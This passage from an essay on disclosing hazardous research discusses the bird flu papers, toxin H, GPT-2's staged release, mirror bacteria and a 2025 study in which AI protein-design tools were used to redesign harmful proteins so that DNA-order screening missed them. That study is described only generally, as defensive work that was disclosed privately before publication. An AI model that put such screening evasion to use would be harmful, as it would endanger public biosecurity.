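| Redaction | The conclusion is useful without the details | Outsiders cannot check the claim, or they fill the gap themselves |
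| Private notice | A few people control the remedy | They do nothing |
| Graded access | Legitimate users are few enough to vet | An approved user leaks the details, or the gatekeeper shuts out critics |
| Permanent silence | No remedy is likely and few others could find it | Another team stumbles on the hazard without a warning |

A holder can combine several of these forms. The lock group could tell the maker privately, delay its paper until the repair is ready, and leave out the working code. But it needs to settle the plan before outsiders hear of the finding, as two teams of virologists learned in 2011.

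### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Of the 860 people with confirmed H5N1 infections since 2003, 454 had died, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Lewis and colleagues. The true death rate is probably lower because mild cases often go unrecorded, but a version that spread easily between people could still be disastrous.

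An American government advisory board on biosecurity then reviewed both papers. Imperiale and Casadevall, who were members, recall that the board first recommended removing the genetic details. American law and policy made this impractical. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government had to either classify fundamental research or leave it open, unless it invoked export controls. Classification was unrealistic because the scientists had done the work in ordinary laboratories. Both papers came out in 2012 with some changes to the text but the full information.

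The dispute publicised the work for months and in the end kept no details from potential misusers. For security alone, quiet publication would probably have been better. But the dispute also led to a pause in such research and to new policies for vetting proposals before the government funds them, and quiet publication might have led to neither.

There was a good case for sharing the details with scientists who monitor bird flu, because they wanted to know which genetic changes to look for. Lewis and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma involving two opponents, one human and one natural. Publishing the details helps people who might misuse them, but withholding them makes the natural virus harder to monitor. Graded access for monitoring laboratories might have eased the dilemma, but someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, and such a system is very hard to set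 up in the middle of a public row.

### A toxin that others could not check

The scientists who described a new botulinum toxin, toxin H, in 2013 avoided the virologists' mistake by agreeing with the journal before publication to withhold the toxin's sequence until a treatment existed. They reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. The sequence was kept confidential because anyone who had it could have produced the toxin by standard methods.

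Most researchers who could have developed a treatment needed the sequence to begin, but under this condition they could not get it until someone had developed one. Other laboratories could not check the alarming claim either. When some of them eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxin worked, so the threat was much smaller than people had feared in the meantime.

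Imperiale and Casadevall still regard the decision to withhold as responsible, given what the scientists believed. That seems fair, but it doesn't justify the length of the delay. Before publication, the team could have asked two independent laboratories to test the antitoxin confidentially. If they had confirmed the claim, the same laboratories could have started work on a treatment. A team that redacts a result should therefore arrange for someone outside the team to see the redacted part.

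### Releasing AI models in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, its text generator, one size at a time. In February 2019 it published the smallest of four versions and described what the largest could do. It released the two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI worked with outside researchers who studied possible misuse and ways of detecting the model's output. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

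This does not show that the delay prevented anything. GPT-2 may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared, or misusers may not have advertised what they were doing. Later models were so much more capable that the worry now looks exaggerated, but OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019. The first announcement also drew far more attention to the full model than a routine release would have. The two Brown University students who rebuilt it finished before the last stage of the release.

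Staged release makes sense if what happens at each stage can change the decision about the next. That requires someone to look for misuse between stages and a developer who is willing to stop. Without both, staging only delays full publication. A stage also can't be undone once people have downloaded the model.

In 2026, developers of AI models with strong cyber capabilities limited who could use the most dangerous functions. Selected organisations got fuller access to find and fix weaknesses in software, and the public got versions that refuse many such requests. Because these models run on the developers' own computers, a developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules, which it could not do with a downloaded copy of GPT-2. This gives defenders a head start until another developer offers similar abilities without the restrictions.

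### Keeping the data behind a gatekeeper

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could get around these checks. The researchers used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins, changing the sequence while trying to preserve the function. The screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. The team did not make the proteins, so it could not say how many would have worked.

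The order in which the team acted matters more here than the result. It privately told the screening software's developers about the weakness and worked with them for months on improvements. The improved tools caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team published its paper in *Science* only after these improvements. The paper explains the weakness in general terms, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. The non-profit reviews applicants and decides how much access to give each one based on who they are and what they need.

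The circumstances were unusually favourable because a few organisations controlled the remedy, they cooperated, and software was quick to change. The bird flu scientists had none of these advantages. They also had no gatekeeper, and the next team can use the new arrangement as a model.

Graded access slows leaks but does not stop them. Suppose each approved user has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of passing the data to someone who will not keep it secret, the same invented rate as for the lock group's confidants. The data would then leak after 50 years on average with ten users, and after five years with a hundred. A gatekeeper that approves everyone with a respectable address would therefore soon protect very little, though approving hardly anyone would recreate the problem of toxin H.

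### The mirror-life warning

The scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 went through nearly every step described so far. Molecules such as proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

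*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in February 2019 at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria without asking whether success would be hazardous. Chemists had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, but nobody at the meeting had examined it seriously. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were present.

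In the same year, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, began paying for Kevin Esvelt's research on biosecurity. As he read about immunology and ecology, Esvelt began to suspect that a mirror bacterium could cause infections that nothing would stop. He was not an expert in all the fields involved, so in February 2022 he described his concern to the microbiologist David Relman over dinner near Washington. Esvelt hoped Relman would find a mistake, but Relman could not. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, and they could not find one either.

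The inquiry became more formal in late 2023, when the organisers asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Some of those who joined had reasons to want it refuted, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the original grant to explore mirror life. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the steps in an immune response that come before antibodies, in which cells have to detect and grasp an invader.

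This was good consultation because it started with a few people, added fields missing in 2019, and included requests for counterarguments. Its weakness is that people who spend months examining a frightening hypothesis together may become more confident than the evidence justifies, and no experiment can settle whether the hypothesis is right without creating something close to the hazard.

#### Why they published

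The group decided not to keep its conclusions private, for reasons it set out in a 299-page technical report. Well-meaning scientists would probably have built mirror bacteria eventually if nobody had objected. The danger came largely from accidents, and people cannot avoid an accident they don't know is possible. Private warnings would not have been enough, because the people who needed them included chemists, biologists and funders in many countries, some of whom had not yet started the work.

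The second reason was that people who might misuse the news could do little with it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the short paper in *Science* that accompanied the report, judged that the capability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. James Smith, who leads the non-profit that grew out of the work, later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people put the cost at roughly $500 million to $1 billion. A terrorist group could not pay for that, but a scientific programme might, and its results could make later attempts much cheaper, so the best time to speak was before anyone had built the difficult parts.

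The report acknowledges that releasing it would draw attention to a destructive possibility, and that publicity is not always the best response to a threat. Releasing it still looks right on the group's own assumptions. Misusers would have depended on the work of well-intentioned scientists, and the warning gave those scientists a reason to stop, so it mostly reduced the help misusers would get. The lock group's paper would increase that help, since 150 burglars could use it immediately.

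Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the American security agencies, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several science funders. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass told Ornes that they were "trying to not blindside anybody". The briefings gave officials time to prepare an answer before reporters called, and made it less likely that a government would first hear mirror life described as a possible weapon.

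#### What the warning contained

The papers outline possible routes to a mirror bacterium, but nobody could follow them as instructions because important steps do not exist yet. The group therefore had few dangerous details to withhold, and it published an extensive analysis of how such an organism might spread and escape immune systems.

The report names a change that researchers might make simply to grow mirror bacteria more easily, and explains that it would make the bacteria more dangerous outside the laboratory. The group accepted a real risk by including this, because someone planning misuse could learn from it too. But to prevent accidents, the report had to tell well-meaning people which convenient step to avoid, and no one can use the information until mirror bacteria exist.

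Adamala and colleagues also distinguished research that should stop from research that should continue. They recommended prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked governments to consider preventing the creation of a few components, such as a full mirror genome. They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Without this distinction, the warning could have frightened funders away from an entire field. They also invited critics to produce evidence that they were wrong.

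#### What happened next

Scientists responded quickly. According to Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, which two members of the group wrote in 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement after a meeting at Asilomar that February. The statement said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The two knew of no scientist still trying to create it. They had also arranged conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies had begun an independent study.

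By October 2025, some of the discussion had moved from whether to build mirror life to how to govern the research around it. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop on that theme, which drew more than 125 people. Ornes reports that by spring 2026 UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and large funders such as the Sloan Foundation had said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026, an advisory board to the United Nations Secretary-General noted that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to build.

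Scientists still disagree about where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins, because she thinks a living mirror cell would follow fairly easily. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make medicines more efficiently, and he sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a mirror organism. Publication let people outside the private group join the debate, but did not resolve it.

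Others doubt the danger itself. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, said that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly. He was also unconvinced that raising an alarm so early made sense. Some scientists point out that immune systems already recognise certain sugars in both left- and right-handed forms, and suggest experiments with harmless mirror molecules to reduce the uncertainty. Adamala and colleagues, who support the warning, had also suggested studying how mirror molecules affect the immune system.

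Money may also have shaped the debate. Open Philanthropy suggested the topic and funded the early research. According to its announcement *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, it also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which coordinates further work. Other foundations contribute too, and some scientists in the original group gave up a research goal by joining. Still, an independent review would be more useful here than another statement from people who were already persuaded.

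The warning has changed what scientists and funders say they will do. Nobody can yet tell whether it made the world safer, because no one was close to building a mirror bacterium and nobody knows which would-be misusers took note. The process took almost three years from the dinner near Washington to the paper, which was acceptable for a danger at least a decade away. The lock group, whose secret would last two years on average, would have to finish its consultation in weeks.

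### When caution does the harm

Caution is hardest to justify when secrecy keeps people from finding mistakes. Toxin H is the clearest example, and disagreements about risk are another. Imperiale and Casadevall note that by some calculations a serious laboratory accident with an altered flu virus was likely in the near future, while by others the probability was near zero. If each side had kept its calculations secret for safety, outsiders could not have found out which assumptions caused the gap, and either side's mistakes could have gone uncorrected indefinitely.

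Restrictions also favour insiders. A scientist who controls access to a sequence can keep competitors from overtaking him, and may sincerely believe that he is protecting the public. A commentary on the toxin H case, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, called it unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. The risk is similar when a company decides who may test its AI model. Well-known institutions get approval easily, while an unknown researcher, or one who has criticised the company, may not. An outside gatekeeper with published criteria and an appeals process reduces this problem, though it costs money and takes time.

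Secrecy can leave defenders unprepared as well. Lewis and colleagues warn that it can hamper emergency response and make well-meaning people more likely to misuse something by accident. Caution may also drive people out of a field. Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that young scientists may avoid research on dangerous viruses because of the ongoing controversy. If they do, fewer people will know how to respond to the next natural outbreak.

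Boyd, who favours restraint, argues that legal censorship causes much of this harm and that a culture of voluntary discretion would avoid it. He wants scientists, journalists and the public to treat discretion as a civic duty and to disapprove of people who publicise weaknesses carelessly. This would be more flexible than a law, but a researcher can read and challenge a formal ban, whereas social disapproval has no clear limits and offers no way to appeal.

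His own examples also show that publicly reporting a weakness does not reliably get it fixed. In 2003 the American Government Accountability Office reported weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials. Four years later its investigators found that the regulator had not corrected them, and the regulator suspended the licensing programme only after that finding. In the meantime, the public report gave misusers information. A secret report might have done no better, though, since the regulator would have been under even less pressure.

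A team that withholds material can reduce the harm this causes by treating every restriction as temporary. It should write down what it is withholding, why, and what would change its mind, then give the note to someone outside the team. It should also set a date when that person can ask it to reconsider. Unless revealing that the finding exists would be dangerous, the team should state in the published version that something is missing and explain how qualified readers can apply to see it.

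The group might publish the lock's flaw in full six months after the maker releases its repair, when most owners have had time to install it. Other makers could then check their own locks for the same weakness, and other researchers could check whether the repair works.
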